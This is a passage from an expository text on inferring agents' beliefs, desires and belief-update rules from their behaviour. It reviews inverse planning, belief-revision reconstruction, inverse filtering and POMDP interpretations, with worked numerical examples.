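The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning, each allowing different goals, with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier moment | Next route |
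|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the simple rule does almost as well as the best planning model, because the two make the same prediction on most paths. Their predictions differ when the dot moves round a wall with a gap that would have been a short cut to B. Even while the dot's latest moves suited A and B equally, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the simple rule gave A and B almost the same probability. Participants were evidently using the whole path and considering what the dot would have done if it had wanted B.

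No single planning model fits all three experiments. An observer who assumes that goals change at random can't predict that an alien will make the same detour again. Assuming a constant goal rules out the explanation that the alien changed its mind. Baker and colleagues conclude that people use different ideas of a goal in different contexts. That is plausible, but it leaves open how people decide which idea to use.

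### Beliefs and desires at the food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents who don't know everything. In one example, a student leaves an office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, so at least one truck is missing, and a building hides the far spot. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

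Participants who watched this concluded that the student likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least. They also concluded that the student had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although that truck appears nowhere in the scene. The walk would have been wasted effort unless the student hoped for something better than Korean food, and turning back showed that Lebanese food wasn't it.

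The researchers modelled the student as a POMDP agent. The observer's probability for a full account of what happened is proportional to a product of four terms:

P(act | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | old belief, percept) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first term is the softmax rule, applied to expected utilities that include a small penalty for every step. The second is conditionalization on what the student sees. The third follows from the lines of sight, and the fourth is the prior. The model therefore takes two of its parts from prescriptive theory and uses them to describe the student.

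Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed about the far spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of the full model and three rivals over 73 scenarios. Two of the rivals each lacked one part of the full model. The third left out mental states and predicted the ratings from the direction of movement, using ten weights fitted to the data.

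| Model | Fit for desires | Fit for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second and third rows support the claim that people infer beliefs and desires together. Leaving out false beliefs also worsened the predictions about desires, and leaving out the effort of walking worsened the predictions about both beliefs and desires.

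The evidence is weaker than the first row suggests. The movement rule predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, although its predictions bunched into two groups and varied little within them. The scenarios fall into seven types of path, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings (partial correlation 0.07), so its success with desires comes from distinguishing the seven types. Belief ratings varied more with the exact layout, and the model predicted a little of that variation (partial correlation 0.28).

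In a second experiment, 176 people inferred what the agent had seen. Three food carts were in three places hidden from the participants, and two of the carts might be closed. The participants knew the agent's order of preference and rated the six possible arrangements after watching where it went. The full model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91, and the movement rule's at 0.61, even after the researchers refitted the rule with 48 weights. An observer who already knows what someone wants can thus learn about the world, as well as about the person, by watching them.

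### Matching people's judgements and getting the mind right

All these correlations measure agreement between a model and human observers. The dots and triangles in the animations had no beliefs or desires, so the participants' ratings could not be true or false. A perfect correlation would show that people interpret behaviour by inverse planning, but not whether they are usually right about others when they do so.

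The choice of scenarios adds to the problem. The researchers generated 78 scenarios but left five out of the analysis because the paths didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent. The results therefore offer little evidence about how people interpret foolish behaviour.

Baker and colleagues think that people may well plan efficiently when they walk towards food, and that observers who expect this will tend to be right. But observers may also expect efficiency in areas such as gambling, where people often violate expected utility theory. They suggest that experiments like the Allais paradox surprise us because we assume that people, including ourselves, are more rational than they are. If so, people's intuitive judgements are a poor standard for testing an observer's method in the cases where the method is most likely to fail.

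### What a wrong choice model does

An observer who uses the wrong choice model can become very certain of something false. Suppose a contestant plays 100 separate rounds with one hearing in each. She trusts a hearing at only 0.7, fears a loss of 3, and follows the softmax rule with strength 2, so she should walk away in about 60 rounds and open the door in about 40. The observer wrongly assumes that she trusts each hearing at 0.85. He calculates that an agent who feared a loss of 10 would walk away 79 per cent of the time, and one who feared a loss of 3 would do so 31 per cent of the time. Her rate of 60 per cent matches neither figure, but it fits the larger loss better, and after 100 rounds his odds are more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of 10. More rounds would make him surer. An observer who knew how little she trusts the hearings would have been practically certain that she feared a loss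 of 3.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model the choices of agents that may be ignorant or hold false beliefs, and that may be biased towards immediate rewards. They model this bias as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value rises very steeply as it comes within reach, so an agent's preferences can reverse on the way to a goal.

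Here is a case of that kind with invented numbers. A man assigns a value of 10 to a meal at a vegetarian café and 4 to a doughnut, and he discounts a reward t minutes away by dividing its value by 1 + t. The café is five minutes from home. One doughnut shop is two minutes from home in the other direction, and another is three minutes from home on the way to the café.

| Where he is | Near doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
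|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 4/3 = 1.3 | 4/4 = 1.0 | 10/6 = 1.7 |
| Outside the shop on the way | out of reach | 4/1 = 4.0 | 10/3 = 3.3 |

A man sets off for a café, ignoring the nearer of two doughnut shops, but ends up eating a doughnut from the other. An observer who assumes stable preferences concludes that he likes doughnuts better, and has to attribute his ignoring the nearer shop to chance. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain the whole path, and infers that he values the café more. If the man expected to be tempted, he might take a longer street that avoids the shop, which the first observer would see as a pointless detour.

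Evans and colleagues also showed people the same kinds of choices and asked what explained them. The participants' explanations, like the model's, included systematic departures from optimal choice, and the results suggest that people allowed for these when judging what someone liked. This is again evidence about human observers, but it supports using a richer choice model if the aim is to reach conclusions that people would accept.

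In the richer model, every bias the observer allows is another way of explaining the same act, just as doubt about the contestant's trust lowered the probability of a large loss from 0.72 to 0.66. The observer therefore needs more behaviour, or behaviour in more varied situations, to reach the same confidence; the doughnut eater's path, for example, is informative only because there were two doughnut shops.

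### Inferred and stated beliefs in games

To check whether inferred beliefs are the agent's own, a researcher needs other evidence of what the agent believes, and the obvious way to get it is to ask. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-player games with three actions per player and state how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action.

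The two sets of answers were largely inconsistent. On average, the players failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random among three actions would fail two thirds of the time, so the stated beliefs were related to play, but only loosely. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model with noise to both sets of data together and still rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind both, so random errors of the softmax kind do not explain the inconsistency.

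They found that players seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing actions. An observer who inferred beliefs from the actions would therefore conclude that the players thought their opponents were less strategic than their stated beliefs implied. It is hard to tell which beliefs the players really held. The question may have prompted them to think about their opponents for the first time, or they may have held the stated beliefs throughout and failed to use them. In either case, the inferred beliefs are probably better for predicting the next action.

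Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, asked whether the beliefs inferred from negotiators' offers were true. In their game, a proposer offers to exchange coloured chips with a responder, and each player uses the chips to move towards a goal on a board. The responder may accept the offer, accept a rival offer that the proposer can't see, or refuse both. A generous offer is ambiguous because the proposer may like being generous or may believe that the responder would refuse anything less.

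Each offer O has a known effect on both players' scores. Ficici and Pfeffer assume that the proposer's utility for an accepted offer is a weighted sum of these effects, and that the proposer expects the responder to weigh them in a similar way. With a single effect, the expected utility of an offer is

EU(O) = w · O × 1 / (1 + exp(−v · O) + exp(z − v · O))

Here w is the weight in the proposer's own utility, v is the weight the proposer believes the responder uses, and z is the value the proposer believes the rival offer has for the responder. The fraction is the proposer's credence that the responder will accept.

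They prove that no two settings of w, v and z give the same expected utilities for all offers. When the weights are positive, acceptance is nearly certain for very large offers, so expected utility rises along a straight line with slope w. Dividing out w then leaves the credence in acceptance, whose steepness determines v and whose position determines z.

Behaviour reveals only the products of credences and utilities, as shown earlier, but this method can separate them because it assumes that utility is a straight line and credence an S-shaped curve. Only one pair of that kind has the observed product. If the true utilities were curved, the method would still return an answer, but some of the curvature would appear in the inferred beliefs. Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge one such possibility, that a proposer might make a generous offer out of caution, to avoid the risk of refusal. Their model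 has no term for caution, so it would have to represent it as generosity or as pessimism about the responder.

They fitted several versions of the model to 536 offers from sessions with 69 people. The table gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that each version assigned to the offer the person made. These probabilities are small because the proposers chose from between about 40 and 400 possible offers.

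| What proposers believe about responders | Typical probability of the actual offer |
|---|---|
| Whatever best explains their offers | 1.71% |
| The truth, estimated from responders' decisions | 1.68% |
| Nothing, since they ignore responders | 1.20% |
| That responders have the same preferences as themselves | 1.11% |
| (Random choice of offer) | 0.67% |

Proposers clearly took responders into account and did not assume that responders were like themselves. The evidence that their beliefs were slightly false is weak, because it rests on the small difference between the first two rows (p = 0.07). In one typical run, the model divided responders into two types, with 67 per cent in the first and 33 per cent in the second. It inferred that about three quarters of proposers believed the types were almost equally common, and that the others believed 97 per cent of responders belonged to the first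 type.

Ficici and Pfeffer checked the beliefs ascribed to proposers against what responders did. This comparison can show that a belief is false, but not whether the proposer holds it. Proposers might well have stated different beliefs if asked, given how Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players answered.

### Automating the inference

In the studies so far, researchers wrote the choice model and the list of possible beliefs by hand for each task. A neural network can instead learn the connection between acts and goals from many examples of behaviour. Mao and colleagues describe one such network from 2018, ToMnet, which learned to predict where agents in a small grid world would go. They also report the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby, who would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations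 a day to learn in the same way.

More recent systems keep the explicit calculation and use language models to set it up. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people seldom describe beliefs with numbers. Instead, people say that someone thinks a key might be in the box, or is certain that it is. The paper's system uses a language model only to translate such sentences into a formal notation, in which words like "might" and "certain" each correspond to a minimum credence.

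| Word | Minimum credence |
|---|---|
| might, could | 0.20 |
| may | 0.30 |
| likely | 0.70 |
| believes | 0.75 |
| should | 0.80 |
| must, certain | 0.95 |

A separate part of the system infers the agent's credences by inverse planning with a softmax rule, then computes the probability that each sentence is true. In the experiment, a player searched boxes for keys that open the way to one of four gems. One group of people wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and another rated them. For instance, if the player walks past two boxes to look in the third, the sentence "the player thought that the key must be in box 3" becomes much more probable.

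Ying and colleagues report that their system's estimates correlated highly with the ratings, while the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini Pro failed to explain them. The team had fitted the thresholds in the table to human data, so the thresholds are not independent evidence of what the words mean. Much stronger language models have appeared since, and the comparison did not include them.

Many true statements about a player's beliefs would be useless as explanations, such as the statement that the player believes the maze has walls. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, investigate the hypothesis that people prefer to ascribe the beliefs that best explain what they saw. They consider three things that could make a belief a good explanation: its accuracy, how informative it is, and whether it helped cause the behaviour. An observer who reports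 only the most probable belief could therefore give a poor explanation by ordinary standards, even with a perfect posterior.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand over almost the whole procedure to a language model. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, the system works as follows:

1. The language model extracts what an observer could see, such as the person's surroundings, actions and words.
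2. It proposes which hidden variables matter, for example a goal and a belief.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the system discards the implausible ones.
4. It estimates each probability that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely the action is given a certain belief and goal.
5. The system calculates the answer. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another hidden variable or takes in earlier events, and calculates again.

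Zhang and colleagues report that the method gave the best results to date on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Unlike the food-truck ratings, these questions have set answers, so a system can be right or wrong. But the writer of each story decides what its characters believe, so a high score shows that a system interprets stories as their writers intended.

The rule for step 5 deserves a closer look. The system scores each model of the person by

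U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, and α is a positive number that sets the penalty for complexity. A new variable goes in only if it raises the score. Consider what this would do with the contestant who walked away. If the model treats her trust in the hearing as known, the probability of a large feared loss is 0.72 and the entropy is 0.60. If her trust is a hidden variable, the probability is 0.66 and the entropy rises to 0.64. The rule would reject the second model on both counts, although an observer who doesn't know how much she trusts the hearing ought to use it. A rule that rewards confident answers will tend to leave out the variables that give reasons for doubt. As the 100 rounds with the wrong level of trust showed, an observer can be very confident because his model has left out the variable that matters.

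## Inferring how an observed agent changes its beliefs

The model of the student at the food trucks includes the assumption that the student conditionalizes on what comes into view. An observer who makes this kind of assumption can work out what an agent believed before the observation began and what it will believe after the next piece of news. The observer can also ask which rule the agent follows to update its beliefs.

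### Reconstructing beliefs from responses to news

Suppose Tom hears, one message at a time, who is coming to a party, and his sister notes how he responds. When he hears that Ann is coming, he expects singing. When he hears that Ben is coming, he no longer expects singing. When he hears that Cleo is coming, he says that Ben isn't coming. His sister wants to know what he believed about the guests before the first message.

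Booth and Nittka, in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*, give a method for answering such questions. They call the sister's record an observation. For each message, it lists the sentence Tom heard, a sentence he then believed, and any sentences he did not then believe. The record may leave out most of his beliefs, but Booth and Nittka assume that it is correct and that Tom heard nothing else relevant in the meantime.

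They also assume that the agent changes its beliefs in a particular way. Its epistemic state consists of a core belief that it never gives up and the sequence of sentences it has received. To work out what it believes, the agent starts with the core belief and goes through the sequence from newest to oldest, adding each sentence that is consistent with what it has collected so far and skipping the others. It believes everything that follows from the result. When news arrives, the agent adds the new sentence to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. This procedure largely satisfies the AGM postulates, except for Success, because the agent rejects news that contradicts its core belief.

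A state explains an observation if its core belief is consistent and if, after each message, it yields the recorded belief and none of the recorded non-beliefs. Suppose the only entry in a record is that a woman hears that the cloud is dark and then believes that it will rain. The preferred explanation ascribes to her no core belief and a single earlier sentence, "if the cloud is dark, it will rain". She must have believed at least this, because a dark cloud alone doesn't imply rain, and nothing in the record supports ascribing more.

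The explanation also predicts how she will respond to further news. If she hears that "the cloud is dark" and "it will rain" are not both true, she will keep her belief about the cloud, which she has only just heard about, and give up her belief that it will rain. If she hears that the cloud isn't dark, she will have no opinion about whether it will rain.

### Building the preferred explanation

Tom's case takes more work. Booth and Nittka start with no core belief and strengthen it only when they have to. For any given core, a series of messages has the same effect on the agent's beliefs as one message that combines them. Each entry in the record therefore becomes a conditional statement about Tom's state before the first message:

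- If he heard that Ann was coming, he would expect singing.
- If he heard that Ann and Ben were coming, he would not expect singing.
- If he heard that Ann, Ben and Cleo were coming, he would believe that Ben was not.

Without a core belief, Tom would accept the combined message about all three guests, so he couldn't consistently believe that Ben was staying away. The method therefore adds to his core that the three won't all come. Working back from the newest message, he now accepts the messages about Cleo and Ben and skips the one about Ann. He still believes that Ben is coming, so the method also adds that Ben and Cleo won't come without Ann. Together, these additions mean that Ben and Cleo won't both come. With that core, he accepts the message about Cleo, skips the one about Ben and accepts the one about Ann, which matches the record.

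Booth and Nittka find the earlier sentences in Tom's sequence using rational closure, a construction that makes every possible world as plausible as the conditional statements allow. The result is a full account of his beliefs.

| Message | What Tom's sister recorded | What the explanation ascribes |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | nothing | Ben and Cleo won't both come. If Ann comes, there will be singing and Ben won't come |
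| Ann is coming | he expects singing | Ann is coming, Ben isn't, and there will be singing |
| Ben is coming | he doesn't expect singing | Ann and Ben are coming, and Cleo isn't |
| Cleo is coming | he believes Ben isn't coming | Ann and Cleo are coming, Ben isn't, and there will be singing |

Tom never said that Ben would stay away if Ann came. But if Tom's beliefs after the first message had been compatible with Ben coming, the AGM postulate of Vacuity would have required him to add that Ben was coming and keep expecting singing. He stopped expecting singing, so after the first message he must have believed that Ben wasn't coming.

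Many other states explain the same record. Booth and Nittka prefer the weakest core belief. They prove that if any core belief explains the record, a single weakest one does, because whenever two core beliefs each explain it, so does the belief that at least one of them is true. Given that core belief, they prefer the sequence that ascribes the fewest beliefs at the start, then the fewest after the first message, and so on.

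Some observations have no explanation. Suppose an agent hears that Ann is coming and then believes she isn't, and later hears that she isn't and then believes she is. To reject the first message, the agent would need a core belief implying that Ann isn't coming, and to reject the second, it would need one implying that she is. Its core would then be inconsistent, and Booth and Nittka choose to offer no explanation rather than call the agent inconsistent.

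In another, much more ordinary example, someone hears that Ann is coming and afterwards has no opinion about whether she is. In this framework, an agent that receives a sentence must from then on believe either that sentence or its negation, so no state explains the response. But people often suspend judgement after hearing a rumour, so when the method finds no explanation, the fault may lie in the assumed rule rather than in the agent.

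### Which conclusions are safe

In an overview of the method, Nittka and Booth point out that if a record has one explanation, it has infinitely many, and that predictions from the preferred one can be badly wrong even if the agent follows the assumed rule. Suppose Tom's sister observes him accept that Ann is coming, then accept that Ben is coming, and then hear that Dan will come if and only if Ann does. The preferred explanation gives Tom no core belief, so his sister concludes that he expects all three. But the record also fits a core belief that Ann and Ben won't both come. In that case, Tom stopped expecting Ann when he accepted that Ben was coming, and he now expects neither Ann nor Dan.

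Nittka and Booth call a conclusion safe if every explanation of the record implies it. To test whether Tom must have believed a sentence at some point, his sister can add that sentence to the non-beliefs recorded for that point and run the method again. If the altered record has no explanation, he must have believed it. In the first example, this test shows that Tom believed Ben wasn't coming when he had heard only about Ann.

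The observer doesn't need to understand everything the agent says. Suppose after hearing about Ann, Tom had asserted something in a language his sister doesn't know, and he no longer believed it after hearing about Ben. She could still conclude that he had believed Ben wasn't coming, since otherwise the news about Ben would have given him no reason to give up a belief.

If the weakest core rejects a message, so does the agent's real core. Learning about earlier or later messages can't change this conclusion, but learning about a message that the observer missed in the middle can. The real core may also reject messages that the weakest core accepts. Suppose Tom hears that Ann is coming and believes it, then hears that Ben is coming and says that Ann isn't. If he heard nothing in between, his core must imply that Ann won't come if Ben does. But if someone told him in between that Ann had cancelled,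 his answers can be explained without any core belief.

The observer can't rule out that the agent has a stronger core belief than the weakest one that fits the observations. If Tom accepts three compatible messages in turn and reports all his beliefs each time, he may have no core belief, or his core belief may be that Ann is coming. The difference would show only if someone told him that she wasn't.

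### Finding out which rule an agent follows

Booth and Nittka fix the rule and look for the beliefs. Liberatore (2015), in *Revision by History*, compares four rules, using a complete record of what an agent heard and of everything it believed after each message. Under all four, the agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the worlds of the top rank. The rules differ in how they rearrange the ranking when the agent hears a sentence:

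- *Natural revision* moves the most plausible worlds in which the sentence is true to the top and leaves the others in order.
- *Restrained revision* does the same, and also breaks ties among the other worlds in favour of those in which the sentence is true.
- *Lexicographic revision* puts every world in which the sentence is true above every world in which it is false.
- *Reinforcement revision*, in the version Liberatore studies, moves all the worlds in which the sentence is true up together until the best of them reach the top, and moves the others down one rank.

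Liberatore gives a history that distinguishes some of these rules. To illustrate it, suppose a woman at first believes only that a meeting is on Tuesday. She hears that it is in the main hall and then that Rosa will chair it, and believes both. When she then hears that it is not on Tuesday, she believes this but no longer has an opinion about the hall or the chair.

Natural revision can produce this history if she initially ranked all the Tuesday worlds above all the others and made no further distinctions. The news about the hall and the chair then reordered only the Tuesday worlds, so when she gave up Tuesday, she fell back on the other worlds, which were still ranked equally. Liberatore proves that neither restrained nor lexicographic revision can produce the history from any initial ranking. Under lexicographic revision she would still expect the main hall and Rosa, and under restrained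 revision she would have some opinion about both the hall and the chair. The history also rules out Booth and Nittka's framework, in which she would have to believe either that the meeting was in the main hall or that it wasn't.

Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible worlds and an enormous number of rankings, but an observer can test for natural revision without searching through the rankings. For each message, the observer finds the most recent earlier belief set that is consistent with it. The agent's new beliefs must be exactly that set with the message added. If no earlier belief set is consistent with the message, any new beliefs that imply the message are compatible with natural revision.

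To show how someone might use such tests, Liberatore imagines a student who has to automate the upkeep of a database. The people who maintain it by hand can't tell her how they rank possibilities, but their logs record each new item and what they did with it. She finds that the logs fit natural revision and none of the other rules, so the maintainers had been following it without knowing.

Other histories give no evidence about which rule the agent uses. Suppose someone believes that A and B are both true, then hears that A is true and B false, and then that A is false and B true. If A and B are the only facts in question, each message leaves only one possible world, so all four rules give the same result from every ranking that matches the person's initial beliefs. Where several rankings fit, Liberatore suggests choosing the one with the fewest distinctions, but leaves open whether there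 always is one.

### Belief changes that fit agents with other rules

Liberatore's tests need a complete list of the agent's beliefs at every stage. An observer who sees only the agent's actions has much less information. Brafman and Tennenholtz look for a description of belief change that such an observer can use for prediction, and do not claim to discover how the agent really works. They note that an agent may have no explicit beliefs, and that its way of updating may be complicated machine code.

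They call an agent's beliefs *admissible* if the beliefs follow two rules. When new information leaves open at least one of the worlds the agent considered plausible, the agent still considers plausible all and only those that remain, allowing for what its own action has changed. When the information rules out every plausible world, the agent may consider plausible any of the worlds that are still possible. The first rule resembles conditionalization without degrees of belief.

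Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the beliefs of an agent that remembers all its previous states are admissible if and only if they match a ranking of the worlds that were possible at the start. At every later point, the agent considers plausible the possible worlds that come from the highest-ranked starting worlds it has not ruled out. For example, the robot that headed for the gap between A and B ranks A and B above C as positions for the can. If it finds the can at neither, it will believe that the can is at C. The observer can therefore summarise a series of belief changes, including responses to surprises, in one ranking.

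A further theorem gives conditions under which he may do so. It assumes a version of the sure-thing principle: if an agent prefers an act when one set of worlds is plausible, and also prefers it when another set is plausible, then it prefers the act when both sets are plausible together. Suppose the observer can explain the agent's behaviour by ascribing beliefs at the start and at each point where the agent learns something that rules out everything it considered plausible. Then he can explain the behaviour by ascribing admissible beliefs throughout, even if the agent updates in some other way.

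The reasoning is simplest for an agent that averages utilities over the plausible worlds. Its later observations sort those worlds into groups. If changing its policy within one group would raise that group's average, the change would also raise the overall average. So a policy that was best at the start is still best within each group, and the observer can ascribe to the agent only the worlds in the group it has reached. The argument is less secure for a maximin agent, because when one group contains a very bad outcome, a poor choice in another may not change the worst case.

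Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the result as support for assuming admissible beliefs, and it does support using that assumption for prediction. But it also means that the assumption's success is little evidence of how the agent changes its beliefs. An agent that made a full plan at the start and then followed it without revising its beliefs could act exactly like one that revised them at every step.

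### Estimating a Bayesian agent's credences from its actions

An observer who assumes that an agent conditionalizes can try to track the agent's credences as they change. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. A filter turns a series of noisy measurements into a posterior distribution over a hidden state, and inverse filtering works backward from the posteriors. In the intended application, an adversary watches us through a sensor and acts on what it concludes, and we want to estimate how good its sensor is and what it will do next.

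Here is a case with two states and invented numbers. A captain sails each night through a north or a south channel. A patrol tries to find the ship with a radar that reports the correct channel with probability t. The ship changes channel between nights with probability s. If π is the patrol's credence that the ship was in the north channel last night, its credence before tonight's report is

π̂ = (1 − s)π + s(1 − π)

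After a report of "north" or "south", conditionalizing gives

π′ = tπ̂ / (tπ̂ + (1 − t)(1 − π̂)) for "north"

π′ = (1 − t)π̂ / ((1 − t)π̂ + t(1 − π̂)) for "south"

Mattila and colleagues begin with an observer who can intercept the posteriors themselves. In the two-state case, two reports of "north" are enough to recover both s and t. Suppose the patrol's credence starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.8 and then to 0.919. Allowing for a change of channel leaves even odds unchanged, so the first report alone raised the odds from 1 to 4. Hence t/(1 − t) is 4 and t is 0.8. The second report also multiplied the odds by 4, bringing them to about 11.4, so they were about 2.85 just before it, a credence of 0.74. Allowing for a change of channel had therefore lowered the credence from 0.8 to 0.74, so 0.8 − 0.6s = 0.74 and s = 0.1.

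An observer who sees only actions has to keep track of every credence the agent might have. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, a work from 2025, describes a filter for this purpose. The observer knows the true state x and gives each possible credence of the agent a weight, which is the observer's probability that the agent has that credence. After the agent's action a, the new weights are

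weight(π′) ∝ P(a | π′) × Σ weight(π) × P(a report that takes π to π′ | x)

where the sum runs over the agent's possible earlier credences.

Suppose the captain knows that s is 0.1 and t is 0.8, and that the patrol started at even odds. Each night, the patrol has a 0.9 probability of going to the channel it thinks more likely, and otherwise goes to the other one. The captain uses the north channel on both nights and sees the patrol go north, then south.

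| Radar reports | Patrol's credence in north | Probability of the reports | Probability of the patrol's moves | Captain's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north, north | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| north, south | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| south, north | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| south, south | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The captain's average estimate of the patrol's credence in north is 0.56, although the patrol has just gone south. The ship was in the north channel and the radar is usually right, so there is a fair chance that the patrol believed the ship was there but went the wrong way.

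The table would have eight rows after three nights and more than a million after twenty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the number of candidate credences grows exponentially, and that different observations can lead to the same posterior, in which case their probabilities have to be added. For example, if the ship never changed channel, the posterior would depend only on how many more reports there were of one kind than the other, and twenty nights would leave 21 candidates.

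The captain has assumed throughout that the patrol conditionalizes and knows how good its radar is. If the patrol overreacts to each report, his estimate of its credences will still look exact, but it will be wrong.

### Whether behaviour can refute conditionalization

It would be difficult for the captain to find out from the patrol's behaviour that it doesn't conditionalize, and the door game shows why. Suppose a contestant starts at even odds, and her bets show that her credence in A rises to 0.95 when a hearing points to A but falls only to 0.40 when it points to B. She seems to be biased towards A.

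But she may be conditionalizing perfectly on an unusual view of the hearings. Let w be her prior credence that the hearing will point to A. Her credence in A before the hearing must be the weighted average of her possible later ones, so 0.95w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.5, and w is about 0.18. She would then think that a hearing points to A about 35 per cent of the time when the prize is there, and about 2 per cent of the time when it isn't. Hearings that point to A would therefore be rare but strong evidence for her, while the more common ones that point to B would be weak evidence.

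An observer can do the same with any two later credences if one is above the earlier credence and the other is below it. If both are on the same side, say 0.6 and 0.9, no weights make their average equal the earlier 0.5. Even then, she may have thought she might hear nothing, and that silence would have made her much less confident of A. If silence never occurs while he is watching, he can't rule this out.

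The observer can rule out such accounts only if he controls what she believes about the evidence. Suppose he shows her how the host produces the hearings, and she accepts that they are equally likely to point to either door. Then w is 0.5 and the average of 0.95 and 0.40 is 0.675, so her response is inconsistent with a starting credence of 0.5.

He can also learn something from plain choices if he varies the odds. Suppose the prize is behind A in 90 per cent of rounds, a hearing points to B, and she has to name the more likely door. If her trust in the hearing is 0.85, her odds on A should be 9 × 0.15/0.85, or about 1.6, so she should name A. If she names B, she may be ignoring how often the prize is behind A, or she may be conditionalizing with trust above 0.9.

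To separate these explanations, the observer raises the share of rounds in which the prize is behind A. A contestant who conditionalizes with trust of 0.92 will name A once the share is above 92 per cent, while one who ignores the share will go on naming B. If she still names B at 99 per cent, she could be conditionalizing only if she thought the hearings almost infallible. That explanation becomes hard to maintain if she has often heard them contradict one another in a single round. Her choices are evidence against conditionalization only if the observer also makes assumptions about what she believes the hearings mean and whether she accepts the stated odds.

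### Updating as if success had not yet occurred

The rule an observer should ascribe to a system also depends on the goal he ascribes to it. McGregor and colleagues describe an invented case in which a system has to succeed at least once but can't see whether it has. The system succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters environment Y, where it needs action B to succeed. It can't sense which environment it is in.

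If the system chooses A, it will have succeeded at least once with probability 0.9. If it chooses B, it is certain to have succeeded at least once, either at the first step or now. An optimal system therefore chooses B.

If an observer conditioned the ascribed belief only on what the system has sensed, he would conclude that the system is 90 per cent sure it is in X. A system with that belief that wanted success from now on would choose A, so the observer would predict the wrong action. In value-laden filtering, the observer also conditions the ascribed belief on the supposition that success has not yet occurred. That leaves only Y, so the ascribed belief fits the system's choice of B.

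The supposition that success has not yet occurred is false nine times out of ten, and the system has no evidence for it. The system can still act on it, because the next action makes no difference if success has already occurred. An ascription updated in this way therefore still fits after the system's next step.

Ordinary conditionalization can describe the same behaviour if the observer starts with a different environment. McGregor and colleagues change the original environment only so that success can occur at most once. After the first step, the system assigns 90 per cent probability to being in X, where it has nothing left to gain, and 10 per cent to being in Y, where B brings success. It again chooses B. The observer can thus say either that the system is certain of Y or that it thinks Y unlikely, provided he pairs each belief with its own update rule. As with Carol's state-dependent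 utilities, he can attribute a lower credence in a state to the system if he also attributes more importance to what happens there.

Value-laden filtering can fail for systems with limited abilities. The absent-minded driver does best by choosing at random whether to turn off, and no ascription that updates by value-laden filtering fits this policy. McGregor and colleagues show that value-laden filtering works for a class of systems if, for any two systems in the class, the class also contains one that behaves like the first until a particular history occurs and like the second from then on. A driver without memory can't switch in this way, because he can't tell that the history has occurred.

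### Reading internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that an observer knows a system's internal states, how each input changes them, and which output each state produces. The observer then attributes beliefs to the system by supplying a POMDP and a map from each internal state m to a credence function ψ(m) over the POMDP's hidden states.

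They set two conditions for interpreting the system as an agent. The first concerns updating. If input i takes the system from m to m′, then ψ(m′) must be what conditionalizing ψ(m) on i would give, allowing for the effect of the system's action:

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) / P(i | m)

The sum runs over the old hidden states h, a is the output in state m, and κ gives the probability of the new hidden state and the input according to the POMDP. P(i | m) is the ascribed probability of the input. The second condition is that the output in each state is the best action for the belief that the map assigns to that state.

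Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a machine based on a two-state problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its credence that the hidden state is 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Under the machine's rules, input 1 changes m from 0.5 to 0.648, and input 2 changes it from 0.5 to 0.12.

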